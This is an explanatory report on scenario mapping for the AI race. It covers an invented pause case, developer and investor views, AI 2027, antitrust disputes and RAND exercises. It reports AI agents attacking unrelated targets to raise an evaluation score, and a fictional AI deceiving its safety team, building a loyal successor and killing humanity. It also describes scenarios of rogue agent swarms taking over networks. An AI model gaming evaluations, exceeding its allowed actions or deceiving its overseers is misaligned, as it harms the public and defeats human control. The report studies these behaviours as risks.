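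Another rule appears to exclude more futures than CFG intended. CFG defined a "clear front-runner" as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a "narrow" American lead as less than a year over the best Chinese developer. It ruled out both being true without an international agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead, the American lead would still count as "narrow" because it would be less than a year, so the rule excludes that future too, which someone mapping the race from a Chinese viewpoint would probably have noticed.

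The expert panel found gaps. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that it might instead settle into a long stand-off, and CFG added this as a separate ending. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the panel independent of commercial interests. That is a reasonable precaution, but it meant the panel had no current developer or investor who could object.

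The two approaches can be combined. Godet's method starts with variables and then identifies the actors who control them. A team that starts with actors can go through a list like CFG's at the end to find technical surprises it missed. One of the 16 variables that CFG dropped is whether a leading company crosses a safety threshold that, by its own policy, should force it to pause. CFG thought it very uncertain whether the company would find a way to carry on. A map of actors can show what might push the company to pause or continue.

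### A three-month pause

In this invented example, a leading developer has finished a new model and is considering a three-month pause to test it before release. Management's draft plan is to announce the pause, ask the two closest competitors to join, and release the model when the pause ends.

The team asks what could happen if the developer goes ahead with this plan. Its map covers the year after the announcement, because a map of only the three months would end before anyone knew whether customers had come back.

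Choosing the actors is harder. Arcade and colleagues found that 10 to 20 actors is workable, and that the number depends on how finely they are divided. The French state, for instance, included a finance ministry and an aviation authority with different objectives. Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) describes the same trade-off in group studies of AI, where a narrow scope gives a partial view and a very broad one can make the process unmanageable.

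The team chooses five actors. It separates the developer's management from its safety team because they want different things and have different information. It leaves out competing companies, customers and the firm that rents computers to the developer. Another team might have chosen differently, so it lists these omissions so that readers can at least object to them.

| Actor | Goals | Beliefs | Levers | Information | Limits |
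|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's management | Keep its lead, avoid a disaster | It is five months ahead | Release, delay, approach competitors | Summaries of test results | Needs investors' money |
| Investors | A return within two years | Delay drives customers away | Withhold money, replace the chief executive | Accounts and launch dates | Cannot judge the tests |
| Rival state | Avoid falling behind | Nobody gives up a lead voluntarily | Fund its own labs, steal the model, propose talks | Public statements, hiring, new data centres | Cannot see inside the company |
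| Safety team | Find dangerous behaviour before release | Three months is enough for half the tests | Recommend delay, resign, go public | Full test results | Does not control the release |
| Competition regulator | Prevent cartels | Joint delays can harm customers | Investigate, fine, publish guidance | Complaints and documents it requests | Works slowly |

Ideally, somebody who has done a similar job fills in each sheet. For a project on farming in China, Linstone wanted Chinese colleagues fully involved, since Westerners tend to produce Westernised perspectives.

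Each person then draws a map from one sheet without looking at the others. If they worked together, the first story told would influence the rest.

Management's map is mostly about the developer's lead. If the tests go well, the developer releases on time and is still ahead. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the developer extends the pause, and if a competitor releases first, the developer cuts the pause short. The best outcome is that the competitors pause too and nobody loses ground.

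The investors are paying for a finished product that earns nothing, and they cannot tell whether the developer is being careful or hiding a failure. Their next payment is due in week six, and they can withhold it or replace the chief executive. They expect the developer to release the product at once if a competitor releases one.

A voluntary pause looks suspicious to the rival state. The rival may conclude that the developer is secretly giving the model to its home country's military, and speed up its own programme. It may also notice that a finished model will sit on the company's servers for three months, and try to steal it. A more optimistic official might see a chance for talks.

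The safety team knows it can finish only about half its tests. On its map, either the team finds a fault and management extends the pause, or management releases the model with the tests incomplete and some staff resign and go public.

The regulator pays little attention to the model. It sees three competitors that have agreed to keep products off the market, which is what a cartel does. It can open an investigation that ends the joint pause, or publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal.

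### Merging and checking the maps

The five maps contain 15 branches in total. The team treats two branches as the same if the same actor makes the same choice and it leads to the same situation. By that rule, three are duplicates, which leaves 12. The rule has to be explicit, or the merged map will mostly reflect the opinions of whoever merges the maps. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA)*, SODA's software combines individual maps into a group map that can highlight both agreement and disagreement.

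| | Branch | Whose map | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests go well and the developer releases on time | Management | Half the planned tests are done by week six |
| 2 | Tests reveal a fault and the developer extends the pause | Management, safety team | The same failure appears in two separate tests |
| 3 | A competitor releases first and the developer ends the pause | Management, investors | The competitor gives a few customers early access |
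| 4 | Competitors join the pause | Management, regulator | Their lawyers ask for a meeting |
| 5 | Investors withhold the payment | Investors | They request a new cash forecast |
| 6 | Investors replace the chief executive | Investors | The board calls an extra meeting |
| 7 | The rival state speeds up its programme | Rival state | It places large new orders for chips |
| 8 | The rival state steals the model | Rival state | Unusual logins on the servers that store it |
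| 9 | The rival state proposes talks | Rival state | Its academics contact the developer's staff |
| 10 | The developer releases with tests incomplete and staff go public | Safety team | Management cancels a scheduled test |
| 11 | The regulator investigates and the joint pause ends | Regulator | It requests emails between the companies |
| 12 | The regulator publishes guidance | Regulator | It asks companies for comments |

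Management's own map contains only the first four branches. Nine of the 12 branches appear on just one map, and the team marks these. They are the easiest to delete, because four of the five people did not think of them. Before deleting one, the team should ask the person who added it what the actor knows, wants or can do that makes the branch possible. If the answer agrees with the actor's sheet, the branch stays. The theft branch stays because the rival state has a motive and three months to try.

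A page has room for twelve branches but not 60. When a map gets too big, the team can keep the full list of branches in a table and draw a separate diagram for each major decision. Arcade and colleagues likewise suggest splitting the most complex cases into separate conflicts, though they warn that fitting the pieces back together is a never-ending task.

The merged branches may also contradict one another. CFG tested its variables in pairs and threes before looking at whole scenarios, and a team can test branches the same way. Twelve branches make 66 pairs, which take an afternoon to check. Three kinds of conflict turn up in these checks.

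The developer has enough cash for eight months without the next payment according to management's notes, but four according to the investors' notes. They can't both be right, so somebody has to check the accounts. If the cash would last four months, the developer can't extend the pause for long after its investors withhold the money.

The regulator needs at least four months to open a formal investigation, which is too slow to end a three-month pause. But the companies could receive a request for documents in week five, and their lawyers might advise them to end the pause immediately. The team rewrites branch 11 accordingly.

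Finally, the rival state believes the pause is a trick, but the safety team knows it is real. The map should keep this mismatch and show the state's view as a belief, because that belief leads to branch 7.

Larger projects can use a more formal check called cross-impact balance. Participants score how strongly each development helps or hinders every other one, and keep the combinations whose parts support each other. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies this method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The check can show that a scenario is internally consistent, but it can still rest on a false assumption that everyone shares.

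### Using the map to change the plan

The team uses the early signs in the table to judge which branch it may be entering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends concrete, observable triggers. In one of its examples, planners should revise scenarios that assume a long wait for AGI once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

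A request for a new cash forecast is a better sign than "investors become nervous" because people could disagree about whether investors had become nervous. Each sign needs someone to watch for it and a decision that it would trigger. Some signs are ambiguous. For example, a state might order chips for reasons unrelated to the pause, so the team should agree in advance what else it would check.

The team can now go through management's plan branch by branch. The plan works if the tests go well or the competitors join without trouble. It doesn't cover a missed payment, a theft or a letter from the regulator. It also starts with management announcing the pause, which would set off several of these problems at once.

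In the revised plan, management makes the announcement only after it has moved the model's files to a more secure system and asked the regulator what kinds of cooperation it allows. Management drops the request for a joint pause and instead offers to share safety findings with competitors, leaving each company to choose its own release date. It also asks the investors to make their payment early and agrees in writing with the safety team which test results would extend the pause.

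MACTOR's influence formula can help identify another change. Suppose the safety team's direct influence scores 0 on the investors and 3 on management, and management's influence on the investors scores 2. The indirect route through management adds min(3, 2) = 2. The safety team can therefore affect the investors, but only if management passes on its message. Management could let the safety team brief the investors directly, so that the investors hear about the risks from the people who ran the tests.

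MACTOR's count of agreements needs more care because actors can want the same thing for different reasons. The safety team and the rival state both want the pause, but the rival state would use the time to catch up. Both might also like the developer to publish its test results. The table would show them as close allies, like the residents and the aircraft manufacturers, although one wants a safer model and the other may be planning to steal it. It therefore helps to write each actor's motive next to its score.

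To ease the rival state's suspicion, the developer could invite outside inspectors to confirm that the pause is real. But inspectors need access to the company, and one might leak what they see. Briefing the investors early is also risky, because some may also own shares in a competitor. These changes create new branches, which the team should draw on the map before management approves the revised plan.

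### How many branches are still missing?

A team can roughly estimate how many branches it has failed to imagine by borrowing a method from biology called capture-recapture. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults their inspections missed.

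For the pause, suppose another team works on the same question without seeing the first map. It ends up with ten branches, and four of them match branches among the original 12. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The reasoning is the same as for the fish. The second team found four of the first team's 12 branches, or a third. If it also found a third of all the branches, its ten branches put the total at 30. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18, so about 12 are missing.

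The six new branches might come from the actors that the first team left out. For example, a competitor might hire the developer's idle engineers, or the firm that rents out the computers might sell the unused time to someone else. Each of these would also give management something new to plan for.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the maps had shared three branches, it would have been 40, and with five it would have been 24. It also depends on what the teams count as a match. "Investors withhold the payment" and "investors demand better terms" might be one branch or two. If a stricter judge accepted only two of the four matches, the estimate would rise to 60.

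The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that one team is no more likely to map a branch the other team found than one the other team missed. Teams that think alike find the same branches and miss the same ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low.

Suppose there are 50 branches, ten obvious and 40 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious branch and a 5% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each finds nine obvious branches and two obscure ones, 11 in all, and the teams share about 8.2. The estimated total is then 11 × 11 / 8.2, or about 15. The teams have found about 14 branches between them, so they would conclude that they had missed only one, when they had missed about 36. This would happen even if the teams never spoke to each other, because some branches are easier to think of.

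Comparing two actors' maps causes the opposite error, an estimated total that is far too high. The maps overlap little because the procedure has each mapmaker look in a different place. The investors' map and the rival state's map share no branches, so the formula would divide by zero. The comparison works better between two complete merged maps from separate teams, each of which has considered all the actors it can think of.

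Teams that work on AI have often read the same forecasts and scenarios, so the estimate will usually be too low. A team that gets an estimate of 30 should treat it as a rough minimum and choose people from a different profession or country to draw the next map.

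## What do developers, investors and safety researchers see?

Since the start of 2025, developers, investors and safety researchers have published accounts of where the AI race could lead. A mapmaker can use these accounts to fill in the actors' sheets instead of guessing. The table gives typical entries for each group, though members of a group often disagree.

| Group | Goals | Levers | Information | Time span |
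|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Keep a commercial lead, avoid a disaster | Release, delay, share safety methods, lobby | Their own tests and incidents, but little about rivals' | Months to about two years |
| Investors | A good return | Supply or withhold money, sell shares, lobby | Accounts, sales forecasts, share prices | One trading day to several years |
| Safety researchers | Keep AI under human control | Test models, publish, resign, go public | Test results if they work at a lab, public documents if not | Until AI can do its own research, and shortly after |

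### Developers who want a slower race

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

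Amodei builds a short scenario on this incident, in which another swarm, just as misaligned but more capable, takes over the entire internet within six to twelve months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The scenario draws attention to a group of AI agents pursuing its own aim against its developer's wishes. The Prague table had no row for AI systems, so a team working from it could easily have missed such a group.

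In June, Anthropic had described a slower danger in an essay on AI that designs its own successors. According to saanyaojha's summary in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, in the essay's third possible future people come to oversee a virtual laboratory, and progress depends more on computing power than on human work. Small flaws in today's models could then grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control. No single release would obviously be the mistake, so a map with branches only for "release" and "hold back" would not show this risk well.

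Anthropic competes in the AI race despite its worries about it. Amodei justifies this by arguing that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

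An invented calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose company A thinks the chance of disaster is 10% if A leads the race and 20% if its rival B leads. If A drops out, B leads and the risk is 20%. If A stays and has an even chance of leading, the risk is 15%, so A should stay. Now suppose A's presence makes both companies hurry and adds 7 percentage points to the risk whoever leads. Staying then gives 22%, and A should leave. In general, staying reduces the risk only if

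*w* × *d* > *a*

where *w* is A's chance of leading, *d* is how much safer A is than B, and *a* is the risk added by the extra competition. In the example, *w* × *d* is 5 points and *a* is 7.

The race to the top could reverse the answer again. If B copies enough of A's precautions to cut its own risk from 20% to 14%, staying gives 19% (the average of 17% and 21%), which is slightly better than leaving. Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies, and A has an interest in overestimating *d*. Labs cannot all be more careful than their competitors, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each might think it is and conclude that it should keep going.

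### Promises that depend on rivals

In its June essay, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It does not promise to pause alone, because it thinks this would only change who is in the lead. But Amodei says Anthropic would stop regardless of what its rivals do if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

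Such a promise is only as good as the checking. In the earlier game between two companies, each scored 3 if neither raced and 2 if both did, while a company that raced alone scored 4. Suppose both agree to pause, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat at once, after which both companies race. The cheat can expect

2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 2*q*

This is less than the 3 points for honesty if *q* is above one half. But if the inspectors are so slow that a cheat keeps enough of its lead to score 3 even when caught, cheating is never worse than honesty, however likely they are to catch it.

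Amodei's plan starts with inspection for this reason. Each company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could watch training as well as test finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic adopted the first step alone, and by November had begun working with embedded evaluators.

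Other developers were already talking in similar terms. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's call on the day he published it. Musk also rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, so a map that shows the two only as competitors is incomplete.

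Critics saw a commercial motive in Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's case would concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. A company in the lead does have something to gain if everyone slows down.

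The essay cannot settle this, because either a sincere leader or a cynical one could have written it. Actions that go against a company's interests are better evidence. Giving evaluators access could embarrass Anthropic but need not delay its products much. Delaying Astra probably hurt OpenAI more, because its rivals had not agreed to anything. A careful map would include one branch in which the leader keeps supporting a slowdown after losing its lead and another in which it withdraws its support.

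### What happens if the money runs out?

Investors can change the race without developing models themselves. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) says $7 trillion is at stake and reports that industry insiders think the race may be incompatible with safety.

Investors have also become alarmed more than once. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (February 2026) described waves of AI-related selling over the previous year or so. Their fears ranged from cheaper Chinese competition to an AI bubble, in which shares cost far more than AI's earnings can justify.

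Rogue AI seems to worry investors much less. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) found in September that the prospect of an AI apocalypse was, if anything, encouraging them. Investors may take a warning that AI could end the world mainly as evidence that the technology is powerful. A developer's public warning could therefore bring more money into the race, an effect that the developer's own map would probably omit.

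If the money did run out, the race might not become slower or safer. Suppose a lab has $12 billion in the bank and loses $1 billion a month. A new model is ready, but testing it properly would take three months and double the monthly loss during that time. The lab could afford this and would have $6 billion left. But if its balance had fallen to $4 billion and investors refused to put in more money, the same delay would bankrupt it after two months, with a month of testing left. Management would then have a strong reason to release the same model at once.

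If funding falls across the industry and every lab has to buy fewer chips, each could face less pressure from the others and spend longer on testing. If only one lab loses its backers, its rivals don't have to slow down, and it may take more risks to catch up. Either event might have little effect on a state-funded competitor.

Data centres create another branch, because a crash could leave fewer developers in the race and give the survivors more computing power each. A company that has signed a long lease on a data centre still has to pay when its share price falls, and if the owner of a finished one goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy it cheaply. The investors' map shows this risk of concentration, along with the pressure on a struggling lab to skip its tests.

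### A crash caused by success

Some investors have written scenarios too. The best known is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the small firm Citrini Research published in February 2026 with the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the story, AI does everything its supporters hoped for. Companies replace office workers with AI agents. Those workers then spend less, so companies earn less and cut costs by buying still more AI. The losses spread from software companies to payment firms and mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from a peak of around 8,000, according to a summary by the newsletter Baseline Crypto.

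The plot reflects what a financial analyst looks for. The section headings listed by Askwho Casts AI, which made an audio version, include "From Sector Risk to Systemic Risk" and "The Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets". The danger is that many investors' bets will fail together. In the story, no AI escapes, no state steals a model, and nobody has to decide whether to release an unsafe system. A safety researcher might call these serious omissions, but would probably not have thought to ask what happens to mortgages when well-paid people lose their jobs, and a government facing 10% unemployment might treat AI companies very differently.

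Shareholders who fear an AI bubble think AI will earn too little to repay its costs, while in Citrini's scenario it works so well that it ruins the customers of the companies that buy it. Both scenarios end in a crash, but they affect the race differently. Disappointing returns would leave little money for new models. In Citrini's scenario, companies keep buying AI during the crash because it costs less than the staff it replaces, so the race can continue through a recession. A map with a single "market crash" branch would miss this difference.

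The scenario has drawn strong criticism as a forecast. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities accused the scenario's believers of ignoring basic economics. That objection concerns how likely the collapse is, so the scenario can still be useful for coverage if its steps are possible.

The scenario may also have moved the stock market, perhaps unintentionally. Bloomberg suggested that the market's dip that week might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors trade on what they think other investors will believe, so a vivid story can move prices even if few readers accept it. A scenario about 2028 may therefore affect developers in 2026, because they need those investors' money.

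### AI 2027

The most widely read scenario from safety researchers is *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI policy researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it more readable.

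The team wrote the story one period at a time without a particular ending in mind, asking at each point what would most plausibly happen next. They started over several times, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their first version ended in catastrophe. They later added a more hopeful branch to show how events could have gone better, but did not present it as a recommended plan.

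Most of the story takes place inside OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models. By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does research far faster than people can follow. The company's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and somebody leaks this to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

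In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government, strikes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills nearly everyone in 2030 once it no longer needs them. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. The company brings in outside safety researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. The government also moves other American labs' computing power to OpenBrain to protect its lead. Humanity survives, but a small committee holds enormous power.

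*AI 2027* forks at only one decision, and a handful of people make it. This follows from the authors' position, since someone who has worked at a leading lab knows how much its staff can see before anybody else. The story's most useful branches depend on that gap in knowledge. The public does not know what Agent-4 can do, the safety team knows but cannot stop it, and the committee has to decide on weak evidence. The scenario shows two risks that a company's own map might leave out: an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a few officials and executives who gain control of a loyal AI.

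Investors, customers and judges have almost no effect on the plot of *AI 2027*. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a related objection in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He argued that the leading AI in the story gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's abilities stay about the same. In his view, other people would also use advanced AI to detect diseases, secure their computers and resist manipulation. His criticism adds defenders who make their own choices to a story that mostly shows people as victims. Better defences would not guarantee survival, though, and one possible reply is that they would come too late.

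The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates more than its plot. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story and estimated that AGI would arrive "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In spring 2026 the team moved its estimates part of the way back towards the original dates. Amodei's account of summer 2026, in which AI's contribution to its own development sped up progress, resembles the mechanism that drives *AI 2027*, though this does not make either of the story's endings more likely.

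Changing the timeline can also change which actors matter. *AI 2027* puts only months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, and a court case or a new law would barely get started in that time. If the same process took four years, judges, legislators and Buterin's defenders would all have time to act, and the map would need branches for them.

Real safety researchers have already used one of the options in the story, public resignation. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz credits the resignation with bringing the safety debate to the wider public that week. Amodei published his essay a few days later, though not necessarily in response. The resignation may have had more influence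 than one would expect from a sheet that says "does not control the release".

### A safety consortium or a cartel?

In GoodAI's 2018 roadmap, C1 joins a safety consortium of developers after people demand one. When the companies attempted something similar in 2026, customers went to court within a week of Amodei's essay. The imaginary team that mapped a three-month pause had expected an objection from the competition regulator, but had left customers off its map.

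On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying users across the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They also cite the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement from July.

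The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation, but they do object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies set the rules among themselves. Rowley and Amodei both say they fear a loss of control, but Rowley thinks cooperation between the companies could help cause it, while Amodei thinks it could help prevent it.

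The companies disagreed about whether they needed a legal waiver. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This is reassuring to someone worried about safety, but a lawyer for the subscribers might treat it as an admission that the companies were coordinating.

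The same conversation can look so different because of antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI, explains that courts judge most agreements under a "rule of reason" that weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they condemn some kinds without considering any excuse, and a standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop making and releasing products.

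Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead describes a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider that testing this in court could take years and end in triple damages.

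He compares versions of a scheme in which developers pause after a dangerous test result. The features that make a pause reliable also make it look more like a cartel.

| Type of pause | What connects the companies | Antitrust risk | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's tests | Intermediate | One firm's failed test still halts another's work |
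| The companies sign a formal agreement | Promises to one another | High | A court may condemn it outright |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The panel includes senior enforcers from seven administrations (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. One suggested quick official replies to companies that describe a plan and ask whether it is legal. This expert opposed a general exemption, arguing that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

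A second expert said the agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, because they have neither the authority nor the expertise. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, since an agency can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another expert thought developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation before models are released. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, and it chose panel members who share a belief in competition. The answers are good evidence of how antitrust specialists see a joint slowdown, but they cannot show how a judge would rule.

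Companies had little guidance on collaborating with competitors when they most wanted it. The Biden administration had withdrawn the government's 2000 guidelines, and the agencies began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In its response to the consultation, the venture capital firm a16z (2026) said that exchanges of information about future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". Investors in start-ups have good reason to fear that the largest labs will set a pace that suits themselves, but labs can hardly coordinate a slowdown without sharing some information about their plans.

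The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He thinks existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument over a waiver. Sharing the results of a safety test is very different from agreeing on a release date, so a merged map should put them on separate branches.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon, but Amodei's November essay proposed legislation with outside audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and rules on the overall pace of progress. Under such a law, C1 or its consortium would no longer decide whether to slow down, and the map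 would need to show what the government wants from the race.

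## How does the race look from different governments?

A government's aims in the race depend partly on whether its country has a leading AI developer. RAND, an American research organisation, has run tabletop exercises on AI crises in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. Players take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. The exercises share a format called "Day After", which makes it easier to compare players' concerns across countries.

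In the American version, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They usually play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their post but do not have to agree with them. Nobody has to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups. RAND's Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and says their aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

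### Washington

RAND ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times. In it, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), one of a series of reports that share that title, players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also debated what was holding American labs back. Many recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested letting the labs use sensitive or even classified data.

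The players' advice depended on what they thought a country gains by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

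All these players had the same role and read the same briefing. A mapmaker who fills in only one sheet for "the US government" would have to choose between their views, so it probably needs at least two, one for officials who mainly fear losing to China and another for those who mainly fear losing control of AI.

China appears in this scenario only as the subject of an intelligence report. No participant has to explain why Beijing started its programme or what it would do if it learned that an American company had reached AGI. Chinese leaders would see the American announcement as the emergency, so a map drawn from their viewpoint would start with it.

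### Berlin, The Hague and Paris

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

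In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run. Until then the government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but now the criminals can switch models.

Officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks, so they depended on the developer's own assessment, which might be biased. Acting against the developer would also mean admitting that the government had backed the wrong project and damaging a company the country regarded as a strategic asset. The government was both the developer's sponsor and its regulator, and it was also responsible for the victims.

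Players also spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis or a routine run of cyberattacks, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on a threshold for a crisis. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. One of their proposals was that a government that funds a developer or buys its products could demand more information about its models in return.

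### How much of the difference comes from the capital?

RAND gave the American and European groups different crises, so the Americans' focus on winning and the Europeans' focus on dependence may reflect the scenarios rather than a difference in how they think. A group told that China is sprinting towards AGI will naturally discuss who gets there first, and a group told that its government funded a dangerous model will discuss the embarrassment.

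Another American scenario helps distinguish between the two explanations. In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible.

| | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | FlowGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Washington | Washington | Berlin, The Hague, Paris |
| Crisis | China or a US company may reach AGI | Rogue AI agents attack computer networks | Criminals misuse a state-backed model |
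| Technical capacity players wanted | Fast assessment of what AGI would give its owner | Fast analysis of AI models and attacks | Independent evaluation of AI risks |
| Preparation players wanted | A framework for working with AI companies | Resilient infrastructure and a response plan | Reviews of cyberdefences and a threshold for declaring a crisis |

The Robot Insurgency players asked for much the same things as the Europeans. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted to be able to analyse AI models quickly, but noticed that most people with the skills to do this worked for private companies. The players also wanted backup systems and a plan written before the crisis. This similarity suggests that the type of crisis explains much of the contrast between Two Moonshots and the European exercises.

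The two groups of players may still differ in outlook. The Robot Insurgency players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so rivalry with China affected even a scenario that was not about it. The European players might also have asked who was to blame if the culprits had been unknown, but their scenario named criminals from the start.

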